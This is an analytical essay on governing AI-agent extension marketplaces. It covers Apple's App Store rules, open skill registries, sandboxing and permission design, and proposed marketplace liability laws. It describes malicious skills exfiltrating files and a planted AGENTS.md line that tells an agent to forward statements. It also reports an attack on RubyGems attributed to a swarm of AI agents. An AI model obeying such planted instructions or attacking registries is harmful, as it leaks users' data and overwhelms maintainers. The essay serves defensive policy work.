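The Information reported in March that Apple had blocked updates to Replit and Vibecode, two "vibe coding" apps, which let people build software by describing it in ordinary language. According to MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026), Apple replied that it had no rule specifically against vibe coding, pointed to Guideline 2.5.2 and said it had stayed in contact with the developer about the violations. Apple's developer licence does let an app download code, provided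 the code does not change the app's primary purpose.

The rest of the March story depends on The Information's sources. The Decoder's *Apple reportedly blocks vibe-coding apps from publishing updates* relays Replit's argument that the generated program ran on a separate virtual machine and appeared in the app only as a web page, much like a link opened in a social media app. Apple's reviewers at first rejected this, but after months of argument they were reportedly ready to approve an update if Replit opened the generated programs in an external browser. The program would be the same either way, so the safety gain looks modest, although a browser separates it more clearly from the app Apple approved.

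In May, The Information reported that Apple was designing a system to admit apps with AI agents while keeping its security and privacy standards. MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps* (2026) summarises the report, which had no details of how the system would work. Apple reportedly wanted to prevent accidents such as a rogue agent deleting a user's content. MacRumors suggested that Apple might discuss the plan at its developer conference on 8 June.

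Apple did change its guidelines that week, but MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) lists no change about agents. Apple tightened its rules on low-quality apps, spam and developers' responsibility for removing forbidden content. It said it would accept new apps in several categories, such as simple timers, only if they were meaningfully different or better.

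In a notice about the Mac in the autumn, Apple said the risks of Full Disk Access would grow as AI agents became more capable and autonomous. Users can grant an app this permission, which exposes files, mail, messages and browsing history. Apple designed it for backup software and complained that other developers were using it in ways that put users at risk. The company promised controls that would require "very explicit user action" to grant the permission. These controls may restrain agents more than any listing rule, because the operating system can enforce a permission on software that Apple never reviewed.

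On 16 October, Apple published Guideline 2.5.19, which bans apps that misrepresent themselves during review and change after approval. It mainly targeted apps that posed as harmless and then offered to make sexual images of real people without their consent. AppleInsider.ru's *Что будет с приложениями российских банков после новых запретов Apple* found nearly identical wording in an older guideline and identified the explicit reference to obfuscated code as the main addition. Developers compress code for ordinary reasons, and *Apple cambia le regole dell'App Store* (2026) raises the possibility that automated checks will mistake this for concealment.

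The October rule is about deception. An agent that writes its own tools adds features after approval, but a developer who tells the reviewers plainly that the app writes and runs new programs has not misrepresented anything. The older Guideline 2.5.2 is a greater risk to that developer because it forbids code that changes an app's features even when the developer discloses it.

The October announcement also included Apple's best evidence that it uses its power to expel. Apple said that in the previous year it stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety issues from reaching customers and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. These totals are Apple's own, and they leave out the apps that got through. Expulsion also fails to deter publishers who plan for it. AppleInsider.ru describes how sanctioned Russian banks disguise their apps as notebooks or habit trackers, collect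 installations until Apple removes the app, and then publish again under another name.

Apple gives other companies a limited part in Siri AI. Developers offer actions, such as booking a table or placing an order, and can teach Siri "skills" that combine several of them. Siri carries out the actions when the user asks. Apple expects to take submissions in the spring of 2027 and has not yet published the terms. The bookkeeper could let Siri sort expenses through her app, but Apple would control the agent.

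### A gatekeeper with its own assistant

Apple therefore sets the rules for other companies' agents while it develops a competing one. Siri AI can use what is on the screen and the user's personal context, and can act through many apps, whereas an ordinary iPhone app may not read data outside its own area. The difference has a decent security justification, since one well-known company is responsible for Siri and can fix it centrally. But the same reasoning would justify keeping every rival assistant weaker permanently. According to The Information's May report, OpenAI was already disappointed that ChatGPT could not see a user's email through its connection to Siri.

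The March dispute raises a similar suspicion because Replit and Vibecode compete with Xcode, Apple's own tool for building apps, and help people make web apps that bypass the App Store. The Decoder reports that the competition lawyer Gene Burrus accused Apple of having a history of blocking apps and features that create competition on its platform. Replit's app fell from first to third in Apple's chart of free developer tools, and Replit partly blamed the blocked updates.

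Vercel's v0, which does a similar job, could still publish updates. This suggests that Apple had not set out to remove the whole category, but it leaves unclear why similar apps were treated differently. Apple's reported demand that Vibecode stop generating software for Apple devices is the hardest part to defend on security grounds, because any such software would have to pass Apple's review before it reached the App Store.

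Some developers also worry about commissions. In May, MacRumors relayed The Information's claim that some hesitated to connect their apps to Siri because Apple might take a commission on purchases made through it. Apple had reportedly told some developers that it would charge nothing at first but might do so later. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had held talks with Apple and did not want to pay one.

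Competition authorities have reduced Apple's commissions and its control over distribution without abolishing either. After discussions with the Chinese regulator, Apple cut its standard rate in mainland China from 30 to 25 per cent in March 2026. It cut the rate in Taiwan from 30 to 26 per cent at the end of October, after talks with the Taiwan Fair Trade Commission.

Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act and a settlement with Brazil's competition regulator also led Apple to permit alternative app marketplaces in those countries. In the European Union, where such marketplaces already existed, Apple made it easier for developers to qualify to run one. Apple's newsroom page *App Store* dates the Brazilian changes to 18 June 2026 and the European ones to 18 August.

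European regulators have also begun to treat access for AI assistants as a competition question. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Meta's policy on rival AI providers' access to WhatsApp. In January 2026 it began proceedings to specify how Google must give competing AI services access to the Android features that its own Gemini assistant uses. A similar duty on Apple would directly affect Siri's privileges, though neither case concerns Apple. Siri AI was still unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the EU in early November, and Apple said only that it was working with the EU to find a way forward. The licence revision that contained Apple's Japanese terms also set requirements for launching voice-based conversational apps with the iPhone's side button, so Apple can evidently extend at least some of Siri's privileges to other apps.

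Apple's defence is security. When it announced the Japanese changes, it warned that alternative marketplaces and payment methods "open new avenues for malware, fraud, scams, and privacy and security risks". This is plausible, since a criminal rejected by one operator can try another. Apple responded by requiring an authorisation process for marketplaces and a check called notarisation for apps, which applies some of its guidelines to software from outside its store.

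Apple itself distinguishes the rules it considers necessary everywhere from those that apply only in its own store. Its rules on truthful identity, consent to data sharing and hidden features also apply to apps in alternative marketplaces in the EU and Japan, but the requirement to use Apple's payment system and the ban on store-like collections of plug-ins do not. Apple can hardly call those two rules essential to security when it doesn't impose them on iPhone apps distributed elsewhere. It still charges a 5 per cent commission on digital sales in apps distributed outside its store in the EU, so developers who leave the store avoid only part of the cost.

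Guideline 2.5.2 applies in every iPhone marketplace, so an agent that Apple rejects for changing its own functions gains little by moving to another one. If such a rule has to cover every marketplace, someone other than Apple could hear the appeals, with the power to see the reviewers' reasons and ask whether Siri meets the same standard.

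## The case for open publication

On an iPhone, Apple's rules apply to apps from every marketplace. On an ordinary computer, people can install what they like, and defenders of open publication want that to remain true for agents. They would let a bookkeeper list her expense-sorting agent without asking anyone for permission.

### Publishing without permission

OpenAI tried a stricter arrangement with the plugins that ChatGPT offered from 2023 to 2024. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each developer had to declare a plugin's operations in a technical format and pass human and automated review. The plugin's code ran on the developer's server and could perform only the declared operations. This was much safer than today's skills, but few developers or users adopted plugins, and OpenAI closed the system in April 2024. Li and colleagues blame the programming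 knowledge it required and how little plugins could do.

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025. Anyone who can write instructions in plain English can write one, and several dozen agent products have adopted the format, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Comparing skills with OpenAI's plugins slightly overstates the benefit of openness, because models also improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's current app directory, which reviews submissions, may also do better than its plugins did. Still, a bookkeeper who can't program could have published a skill but not a plugin.

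Openness also lets outsiders inspect the code. DeepSeek released its harness under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to read, alter and redistribute it. The harness logs everything the model receives, so a user can trace an odd action back to the instruction behind it. But when a skill in the standard format runs a script, only the script's output reaches the model, so the log would not show that the script had also copied a bank statement.

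Somebody has to read the script itself. One developer has built a tool that scans the source of a DeepSeek plugin before installation, and published it on PyPI, a public registry of Python code. The developer built it because they believed nobody else was checking what plugins do.

OpenClaw's maintainers put more weight on independence. The project's slogan is "Open source · Runs on your machine · Nobody's business model", and its founder, Peter Steinberger, wants it to remain a place for "people that want a way to own their data". To serve this aim, the assistant keeps its memories in simple text files on the user's own machine (Fortune, 2026). *Entries for April 2026* (2026), a blog that defends the project, adds that a business building on an open harness can switch to another company's model, or to its own machines, if the price goes up. The blog also claims that rival companies have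 an incentive to spread disinformation about OpenClaw. It may be right, but there are still malicious skills on ClawHub.

Steinberger told Fortune that he was losing up to $10,000 a month on the server. In February 2026 he joined OpenAI, which also sponsors OpenClaw, and he planned to put the project into a foundation. If OpenAI ever neglected the project or steered it, other developers could continue from a copy of the code. Copying ClawHub would be harder because its publishers and users would also have to move.

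The claim that open projects repair faults faster has mixed support. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a study that compares agent platforms, counts more than 1,800 contributors to OpenClaw by late April 2026 and classifies over 50 derivatives, whose developers mostly changed the security, the way the agent executes tasks and where it runs. Outsiders evidently worked on OpenClaw's weak points without waiting for its maintainers. But a repair in a derivative protects only the people who use that derivative, and the study also finds that OpenClaw's rapid development outpaced its security governance. A public tracker added nine security entries in four days in March. Neither the number of contributors nor the number of known flaws shows how long flaws stayed open, so neither can establish that open projects repair them faster.

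### One folder or the whole disk

When OpenClaw added virus scanning to ClawHub, its maintainers warned that this was "not a silver bullet" and told users to review the permissions a skill requests. ClawHub blocks skills that the scan labels malicious but keeps suspicious ones available with a warning. An operator who leaves suspicious skills available is relying on other safeguards, mainly runtime containment, to limit the damage.

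Li, Wu and colleagues describe the problem that containment has to solve. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of all actions the agent can take, and $\mathcal{D}$ the actions that a skill declares. The user reads about $\mathcal{D}$ and approves the skill. What the skill actually gets is $\mathcal{A}$, in every later session, even if its publisher rewrites the instructions. The user has therefore unknowingly granted

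$$\mathcal{A} \setminus \mathcal{D},$$

which is everything the agent can do that the skill never mentioned. For the expense sorter, $\mathcal{D}$ might be reading one folder of statements and writing a spreadsheet. The rest would include reading the user's tax returns and emailing them to a stranger.

Now suppose the sorter asks for the whole disk.

Isolated execution means running the agent, or just the extension's scripts, in a virtual machine or container, a closed environment that holds only what the user puts there. This shrinks $\mathcal{A}$ itself. If the user puts in only the statements folder, the tax returns will not be there for the sorter to read, whatever code the agent writes and even if nobody notices a request for the whole disk. The sorter could still corrupt the statements, or send them away if the environment has an open internet connection. Isolation is also awkward for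 an extension that tidies all of someone's documents, because it legitimately needs most of the disk.

Separate permissions would give each extension its own limits, as a phone does for apps. If a sorting extension requested access to the whole disk, the harness would show the request, and the user could grant access to one folder instead. The sorter also would not inherit wider access that the user had given another extension. But this control stops nothing if the user clicks "allow". It may also fail once the sorter has passed a statement to the agent, because a second extension with permission to send email could send it on.

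The skill format has only the beginnings of such a system. An author can list the tools a skill may use, but the standard does not require a harness to enforce the list. Li, Wu and colleagues found that Claude Code applies the list when authorising tools, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, ignores it. They also propose tying each approval to a fingerprint of the skill's files, so that a changed skill would need new approval. Reapproving a skill after every small correction would be tiresome, and they suggest requiring it only for large changes.

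The third control makes the harness pause for approval before consequential actions, such as deleting files or sending data to a new address. This could stop a sorter that openly tries to upload 400 documents. It does much less when the action is "run sort.py" and the script opens the documents itself. OpenClaw acknowledges that its approvals cover the exact request and, as far as possible, the files it names directly, but not everything a program may load once it starts, and recommends sandboxing for strong boundaries. Anthropic similarly describes Claude Code's approval check for deleting important folders as "a permission gate, not a sandbox".

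### Approval by habit

Approval also works only if the user reads the prompt. Li, Wu and colleagues point to early versions of Android, where frequent permission requests taught people to accept them all. As an invented example, suppose an agent makes 40 requests a day over 250 working days, and one of those 10,000 requests is harmful. Reading each for ten seconds would take about 28 hours a year. Until the harmful request arrives, it is reasonable for a user to approve requests without reading them, because doing so saves that time and the other 9,999 are harmless.

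Asking less often can fail too. A single request for "access to files" covers both the statements and the tax returns, and a user who wants the sorter to work will accept it. Isolation would help, because actions inside the statements folder can do only limited harm and need no prompt. The harness could then ask only when an action would cross that boundary. A monthly request to contact an unfamiliar server would be unusual enough that many people would read it. Li, Wu and colleagues still consider a consent system that works for non-experts an unsolved problem.

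OpenClaw avoids approval fatigue by letting commands run on the user's computer without prompts by default, which its documentation calls "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". The maintainers assume one trusted operator. That assumption is reasonable while the operator is the only source of instructions, but every skill the operator installs adds another source.

### How open hubs came by their rules

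Hubs that let anyone publish have tended to start with few rules and add more after a controversy. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) traces this process at three hubs.

Hugging Face's first terms of service, from May 2021, reserved the right to remove anything that concerned the company but gave almost no guidance on which models it would accept. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan board notorious for far-right hate. A chatbot he built on the model had posted on that board more than 30,000 times. Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the project but was willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let casual visitors try it. The staff eventually blocked all access.

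That August the company published a content policy that set clear guidelines for comments but offered only a public discussion for models. In June 2023 it replaced that policy with one list of restrictions for everything on the site. The restricted content included malware, fraud, harassment and code designed to break into computers. Staff would also consider a model's origin, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

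Hugging Face also enforced publishers' own licences, which could go wrong. In 2023 it removed a model that apparently made a synthetic Xi Jinping sing, on the ground that the licence of an underlying component banned political activities. The company later said the rightsholder had requested the removal. Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether officials had applied pressure, and point out that many countries would treat such a model as legitimate satire.

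GitHub has faced problems closer to those of an agent marketplace, because security researchers publish working attacks there to test defences. In 2021 GitHub removed code that exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. Hackers were already using those flaws, but Microsoft owns GitHub, and researchers complained that the company was suppressing normal research. GitHub drafted a rule against malware that supports active attacks, consulted its users and adopted a narrower rule about attackers who use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware. Under the narrower rule, GitHub could obstruct automated downloads while leaving the code available to people. A skill registry will need a similar distinction, since a skill that tests a company's passwords and one that steals them may contain nearly the same instructions.

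GitHub did not always enforce its own rules. In 2019 it removed copies of DeepNude, a program that made fake nude images of women, but Gorwa and Veale still found several on the site in autumn 2023.

Civitai, a hub for image models, opened in late 2022 with virtually no moderation. In mid-2023 it banned suggestive images of real people and began requiring human review of new images from any model labelled as depicting a real person. The uploader supplied the label, so anyone making abusive images could avoid the review by leaving it off. In April 2024 Civitai launched a private storage service that lets users keep a model after the site has deleted it.

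The hubs often rewrote their rules in those years, so today's wording may differ. Hugging Face has since started scanning files. According to OpenClaw, VirusTotal checks files there against a database of known threats.

All three hubs concluded that they needed rules, which counts against publishing with no conditions. But Gorwa and Veale also found that hubs usually preferred to add obstacles, such as requiring an account or switching off one-click use, rather than remove material. ClawHub could do the same with suspicious skills by letting anyone read the files but removing the install command. Researchers would lose very little, and fewer casual users would install a suspicious skill by accident.

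### Settings for people who never open the settings

The obvious objection is that ordinary users cannot set up containment. DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* advises people to run its harness in a dedicated virtual machine or container with limited privileges, and to install only reviewed plugins from trusted sources. It also warns that the agent may follow commands embedded in content it reads. Most of the bookkeeper's clients won't know what a container is or which plugins have been reviewed.

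OpenClaw appealed to non-technical people because they could control it from a messaging app, it had access to the whole system, and anyone could publish skills for it. The ASTELD study finds that these same choices created its most serious vulnerabilities, which strengthens the objection. Steinberger seems to recognise the difficulty. In his announcement, quoted in *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026), he says he next wants to build an agent "even my mum can use" and that this will need "a lot more thought on how to do it safely".

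Professional administrators can struggle too. Purdue University's research computing centre used to publish permission files for several coding agents and described them as enforced across its systems. Purdue RCAC's *Harness Settings (Retired)* explains that the centre withdrew the files after testing, because each user installs their own harness and a central file "does not reliably control it".

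Defenders of openness can reply that the harness should come with safe default settings, so the user has nothing to configure. This is right in principle, and Li, Wu and colleagues also want sandboxing to be a baseline requirement. Current open harnesses only partly provide it.

OpenClaw's *Security* page claims "conservative defaults", which is a fair description of its protection against strangers. On a regular installation, the program that receives messages accepts connections only from the same computer, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code. The defaults offer far less protection against an extension that the user has installed because, as OpenClaw also states, sandboxing is off unless someone turns it on.

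DeepSeek Harness does better because its default mode lets the agent change files only in a chosen workspace, according to an installation guide from Verdent, a software vendor. The limit does not cover reading files or using the internet. A smaller open harness, described in docs.rs' *zagens-cli 0.8.3*, has a similar recommended default. It permits reading the entire disk, partly because programs need tools and libraries stored all over it, but allows changes only in the working folder and any other folders the user names.

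NVIDIA offers OpenClaw users a stricter arrangement called NemoClaw. According to NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls*, NemoClaw confines changes to two folders and either blocks internet addresses that are not on a list or asks the operator about them. The table shows what each arrangement would do if the sorter tried to use the whole disk.

| Set-up | Changing files elsewhere on the disk | Reading the tax returns | Sending them to a new address |
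|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, default | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| DeepSeek Harness, default | Blocked | Possible | Possible |
| OpenClaw inside NemoClaw | Blocked | Possible if the user has put them within reach | Blocked unless the operator approves |

DeepSeek's default therefore protects files on the disk from damage but not from theft, which was the purpose of the ClawHub attack. By NVIDIA's own description, NemoClaw comes closest to what the bookkeeper's clients need. It is a good argument for open code, which let another company add the missing protection, but it is a poor example of a default because people have to know about it to install it.

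Even the protection against damage is incomplete. Many agents read standing instructions from a file in the working folder, often called AGENTS.md. A sorter that can write to that folder could add a line telling the agent to forward every future statement, and the line would remain after the user uninstalled the sorter. Harness makers could prevent this by making such files read-only unless the user agrees to a change. DeepSeek's plugins are harder to restrict. The PyPI scanning tool's developer describes them as arbitrary code running inside the harness with the user's keys and files, so a limit on the agent's actions might not restrain the plugin at all.

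An open registry cannot control these settings because the same skill may run in dozens of harnesses with different limits. But it could require every skill to declare the folders and internet addresses it needs. Li, Wu and colleagues would like the skill standard to make this declaration mandatory. Anyone could still publish, and the bookkeeper would have to add only a few lines. A harness that enforced the declaration would confine the bookkeeper's sorter to its declared folder even after a thief had taken over the bookkeeper's account, at least until the thief published a version that declared broader access.

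## The case for legal duties on marketplaces

ClawHub could require those declarations and harness makers could enforce them, but both steps would be voluntary. Several researchers and politicians doubt that voluntary effort is enough and want the law to place duties on marketplaces, agent makers, or both. The ideas below were all still proposals in early November 2026.

### Victims who never installed anything

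Suppose an accountant installs the bookkeeper's expense sorter, and a thief then publishes an update that leaks the clients' bank statements. The clients never chose ClawHub, so they cannot punish it by going elsewhere. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, gives this as one reason not to leave accountability to the market, because market pressure works only where people can choose whom they deal with. Even people who can choose may prefer not to check an agent's identity, because checking costs money, delays the transaction and can turn business away.

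Careful users also have little information for judging agents. *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes an index of 67 agents that Kolt and other researchers compiled from public documents and letters to developers. Fewer than 20 per cent of the developers disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10 per cent reported an outside safety evaluation. The index predates OpenClaw, but *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a similar problem on the sites where people began hiring agents in early 2026. New agents can join cheaply and the sites verify little, so clients can hardly tell whether an agent is reliable until it has a long work history.

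When something goes wrong, it is often unclear who should pay. Jiang and colleagues found that platforms rarely have clear ways to assign responsibility for harm caused by a third-party skill. Some contracts do assign responsibility clearly, but in the seller's favour. The law firm Dickinson Wright, in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

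The case for regulating marketplaces in particular is mostly practical. To enforce a rule against the publishers of DeepSeek's 35,000 or so plugins, a regulator would have to find thousands of people in many countries, some of whom use only a screen name. If those plugins were in one marketplace, the regulator could write to its operator, who could apply the rule to all of them.

### Six duties and a forwarded attachment

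The fullest list of such rules is in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* by Kostakis Bouzoukas (2026), a London technologist who works on platform governance. The paper gives a hypothetical example of a small finance team whose agent sorts invoice emails and saves the attachments to a shared drive. Someone adds an extension that is supposed to match invoices to payments. It requests wide access to the team's email and documents, which the job seems to justify. A week later, a supplier calls because the extension has forwarded a confidential attachment outside the company.

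Nobody can find a clear record of which extension ran or what it sent. The marketplace cannot be sure who the publisher is or whether the extension has changed since the team installed it. It also does not know which other customers are at risk, or whether switching the extension off would work. Bouzoukas concludes that a marketplace is not ready to distribute such extensions at scale until it can establish from its own records what ran, what access it had at the time, what it changed, and when it was stopped. He proposes six minimum duties, which the table applies to the finance team.

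| Duty | What the marketplace must do | What the finance team would have had |
|---|---|---|
| Verified publisher signature | Check who published the extension, track its versions and detect changes, so that uploading it again does not hide its source | The publisher's identity, and whether the extension changed during the week |
| Clear access disclosures | State in plain language what the extension can reach and do, and grant only the permissions it needs | Notice before installation that it could send email as well as read it |
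| Restricted defaults | Start sensitive actions in a limited mode and prevent rapid, repeated high-risk changes | A chance to stop the message, if forwarding counted as sensitive |
| User-visible records | Give users a readable history of what ran, the access it used and what changed | The time, the file and the address it went to |
| Working kill switch | Disable an extension, or one of its permissions, quickly enough that it really stops | Confidence that no more attachments would leave |
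| Removal timelines and notification | Remove abusive extensions within a stated time and tell affected users | A warning, possibly before the supplier called, if another customer had reported it first |

Only the disclosures and restricted defaults could have stopped the first attachment from leaving the company, and the disclosures might well have failed. A tool that reconciles invoices plausibly needs access to email and files, so an accurate description of its access would have deterred few people. Bouzoukas aims for rapid containment and clear evidence, and does not expect perfection. The records would at least show how many attachments had left.

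A greater difficulty is that many marketplaces do not hold the records he wants. ClawHub supplies a folder of files that runs on the user's computer. The harness there is in the best position to record the agent's actions. A law based on his duties would therefore have to make the harness maker responsible for the activity history and the kill switch, or bar marketplaces from serving harnesses that lack these features. OpenAI could perform all six duties for ChatGPT apps because it runs both the directory and the harness.

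Bouzoukas would also make marketplaces publish two figures. Coverage is the percentage of extensions with verified publishers and clear disclosures, and response is the typical time it takes to disable an extension and to remove it once someone has found it malicious. Both figures can mislead. A marketplace with 1,000 extensions could report 95 per cent coverage even if the 50 it missed included its most popular one. If 90 of 100 removals took an hour and the other ten took a month, the median would still be an hour. Weighting coverage by number of installations and publishing the slowest removal times would help. The safeguard Bouzoukas proposes is to let independent reviewers check a sample of cases against the underlying logs.

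He suggests that consumer protection authorities, such as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), could enforce the duties. Public bodies could also write them into their purchasing contracts, which would need no new law. That would influence companies that want government customers, but it would probably have little effect on a registry run by a hobbyist.

### Four jobs for an intermediary

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, had already made a similar argument about the companies that rent out the computing power for advanced AI. They argue that these cloud providers should have legal obligations as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks must check their customers to prevent money laundering. They describe four roles:

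- A securer protects AI models and confidential data from theft.
- A record-keeper keeps information about customers and how much computing power they use.
- A verifier checks who the customers are and whether their work matches what they have reported.
- An enforcer limits or cuts off customers who break the rules.

An extension registry can take on part of the first role. It can protect publishers' accounts and the files it stores, so that nobody replaces the expense sorter with a malicious copy, but it cannot secure the computer the sorter runs on.

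Record-keeping carries over better to marketplaces. Heim and colleagues consider it highly feasible for cloud providers, which already track usage to bill for it. A registry can likewise record who published each version and when, but its records would not cover what happened after the download. A central log of that activity would create a new risk, because it could reveal which documents each user's agent had opened. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, raises a related worry, that governments could force cloud providers to inspect and disclose customers' data. Storing the activity history on the user's own computer would avoid much of this problem.

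A registry can check content more easily than a cloud provider can, because it can read the skills it publishes. A cloud provider can make an informed guess about what its machines are doing. In one set of experiments, classifiers distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy, though Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each false alarm could go to a regulator. To check the details, the provider would have to read the customer's code or data, which providers do not do without permission unless the law or maintenance requires it.

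Checking identity is harder. Heim and colleagues deliberately limit their scheme to the few customers who can afford the computing power for the most advanced models, and those customers have to pay a bill. ClawHub's publishers pay nothing and need only a GitHub account that is at least a week old.

The fourth role fits marketplaces least well. A cloud provider can stop a customer's work by cutting off access to its machines, but delisting the sorter from ClawHub leaves installed copies running. Only a marketplace operator that also controls the harness, as OpenAI does, has a comparable power.

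Even a cooperative cloud provider can do little about software that runs elsewhere. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, checking or restricting AI models during use. Fifteen rely on technology that is already in commercial use. By its ratings, 13 of the 20 would work adequately against an unsophisticated user but only three against a highly capable one, and none would stop a government that ran the model on its own machines. It also finds that limits enforced by the harness can survive when someone retrains the model to misbehave, but not if that person also controls the harness, which is a reason to worry about DeepSeek's replaceable sandbox.

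Heim and colleagues would also regulate the intermediaries, with spot checks and perhaps licences. They worry most about cloud providers that own an AI developer or depend on one, since the provider and the developer then both profit from false reports. Apple and OpenAI have a similar conflict of interest because they run stores and make their own agents.

### What Congress has been offered

Most of the bills before the US Congress concern agents and their makers, and would affect extension marketplaces only indirectly.

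Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. It would let people send an agent of their choice to shop or manage accounts for them on large online platforms. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), a summary of the June draft, says that the agent's provider would first have to register with the FTC, which could remove providers from its register if they broke their duties. Agents would have to keep real-time records, avoid foreseeable harm to the user and get the user's express consent before passing on their authority. According to CyberScoop, providers would also have to link each agent to the identity of its human operator.

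It is less clear how much this registration would achieve. Warner's office wrote that only registered agents could enter the large platforms, but CyberScoop reported that the FTC could not bar platforms from using providers that did not meet the standards.

Under the bill, independent bodies could certify agents, and a court would presume that a certified provider had complied unless the other side proved otherwise. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, warns that keeping an agent faithful to its user, and verifying that it has stayed so, is a very hard technical problem. Extensions make it harder, because the certifier would test the agent before the bookkeeper added the expense sorter. She apparently would not have to register the sorter, since the bill regulates agents' providers. But providers would have to take reasonable measures to keep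 their agents within the rules, which would give them a reason to be choosier about extensions.

Other politicians want to make it easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that it would set back American AI and the economy. In October 2026 Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes penalties for people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage, and for developers who omit reasonable safeguards when they know, or should know, that their agent can hack. The article mentions no duty on marketplaces.

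Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill of March 2026 might come closest to creating a legal duty for marketplaces. Roll Call (2026) reports that it would impose a duty of care on AI developers and phase out legal protections for websites that host other people's content. A registry that hosts skills uploaded by others could therefore lose its protection. In 1996 Congress largely shielded online platforms from liability for what their users post, and Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) argue in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* that it would be a mistake to do the same for AI companies.

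*Delegation Rights* (2026) sensibly proposes placing responsibility on whoever can best prevent, monitor or control the risk. In the invoice case, the publisher would be responsible for writing an extension that stole attachments, the marketplace for ignoring earlier reports about it, and the harness maker for keeping no log. The finance team would bear some of the loss if it had overridden an explicit warning. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that Warner's bill does not settle such questions.

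The best reason to hold the marketplace liable as well as the publisher is that the publisher may be a thief with false documents and no money. But if the marketplace had to pay for every loss, a free registry would probably close or delete anything slightly doubtful. Liability only for carelessness would be easier to defend. It would also be closer to existing practice, since few legal systems hold people responsible for events they could not foresee or control, according to *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025).

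Warner's draft would also require large platforms to report suspected privacy and security violations to the FTC, and to publish a report whenever they refused an agent on those grounds. A companion bill on the development of advanced models would create only a voluntary reporting system. Bouzoukas's notices would go to users, who could act on them at once but could not warn other marketplaces. A regulator that received reports from every marketplace could notice that a publisher banned from one had opened an account on another.

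Heim and colleagues raise the possibility of licences, with cloud providers able to refuse to run a model whose developer lacks the required approval. The rules could become stricter as a system gains users, access to the outside world and the ability to act with little supervision. On these criteria, an agent that moves money for a million people might need a licence, while an expense sorter that reads one folder would not. Heim and colleagues leave the exact thresholds to further research.

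### Evidence first

Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, thinks much of this research should come before the rules. Its report *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* (Pratt and Khan, 2025) argues that nobody yet knows enough about how people will use agents or what effects the agents will have. It urges policymakers to gather evidence through sandboxes and testbeds before writing prescriptive regulations. A sandbox is a legal arrangement that lets companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. The report sets out 12 main research questions and 45 narrower ones, including how to implement licensing and audits.

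The report's timing supports its caution. It came out on 30 September 2025, and the following month Anthropic introduced skills, which are folders of plain-English instructions. A detailed law drafted that September would have been about agents that click through web pages, and might have missed skills. Definitions are also still unsettled. Brookings reported that participants at a workshop could not assume a shared understanding of what an AI agent is.

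But the report also assumed that reliability and security problems were holding back widespread adoption, and that this delay would give policymakers time to prepare. Thirteen months later, DeepSeek Harness had 1.54 million daily users, by DeepSeek's count.

Sandboxes also miss some of the most important evidence, because developers of malicious extensions will not apply to join them. Testbeds could fill the gap by running such extensions against simulated users, but good ones are scarce. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* describes the lack of realistic, reproducible testbeds as a bottleneck for research on agents that act for different people, since much of the existing work uses simplified games and simulated social settings.

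Partnership on AI's argument is much stronger against licensing than against record-keeping. A badly chosen licensing threshold could keep useful agents off the market for years. A duty to record publishers, versions and removals would be less burdensome and would produce the evidence Partnership on AI wants. Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, from a 2026 workshop held with Brookings, recommends both kinds of measure, including standard agent identifiers, model registries, evaluations and sandboxes.

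### Small registries and easy exits

Minimum standards can protect large companies by imposing costs that small ones can't afford. Bouzoukas thinks this will happen only if compliance becomes a proprietary badge, because small marketplaces can implement the basic mechanisms. This is plausible for signatures and access disclosures, which software can mostly handle, but less so for duties that need people. If someone spent half an hour checking each of DeepSeek's 35,000 plugins, one pass would take 17,500 hours, or a year's work for ten people. DeepSeek could hire ten reviewers, but a volunteer-run registry could not. Such a registry would also need someone on call at weekends to meet a legal deadline for removing malicious extensions.

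Attacks can overwhelm established registries too. Dickinson Wright reports that RubyGems, a software registry, had to pause new sign-ups in May 2026 after an attack involving hundreds of packages. Independent researchers later attributed the attack to a swarm of OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. If agents can publish packages faster than volunteers can read them, pausing sign-ups may be the best a small registry can do, and the law should probably treat a pause as a reasonable response.

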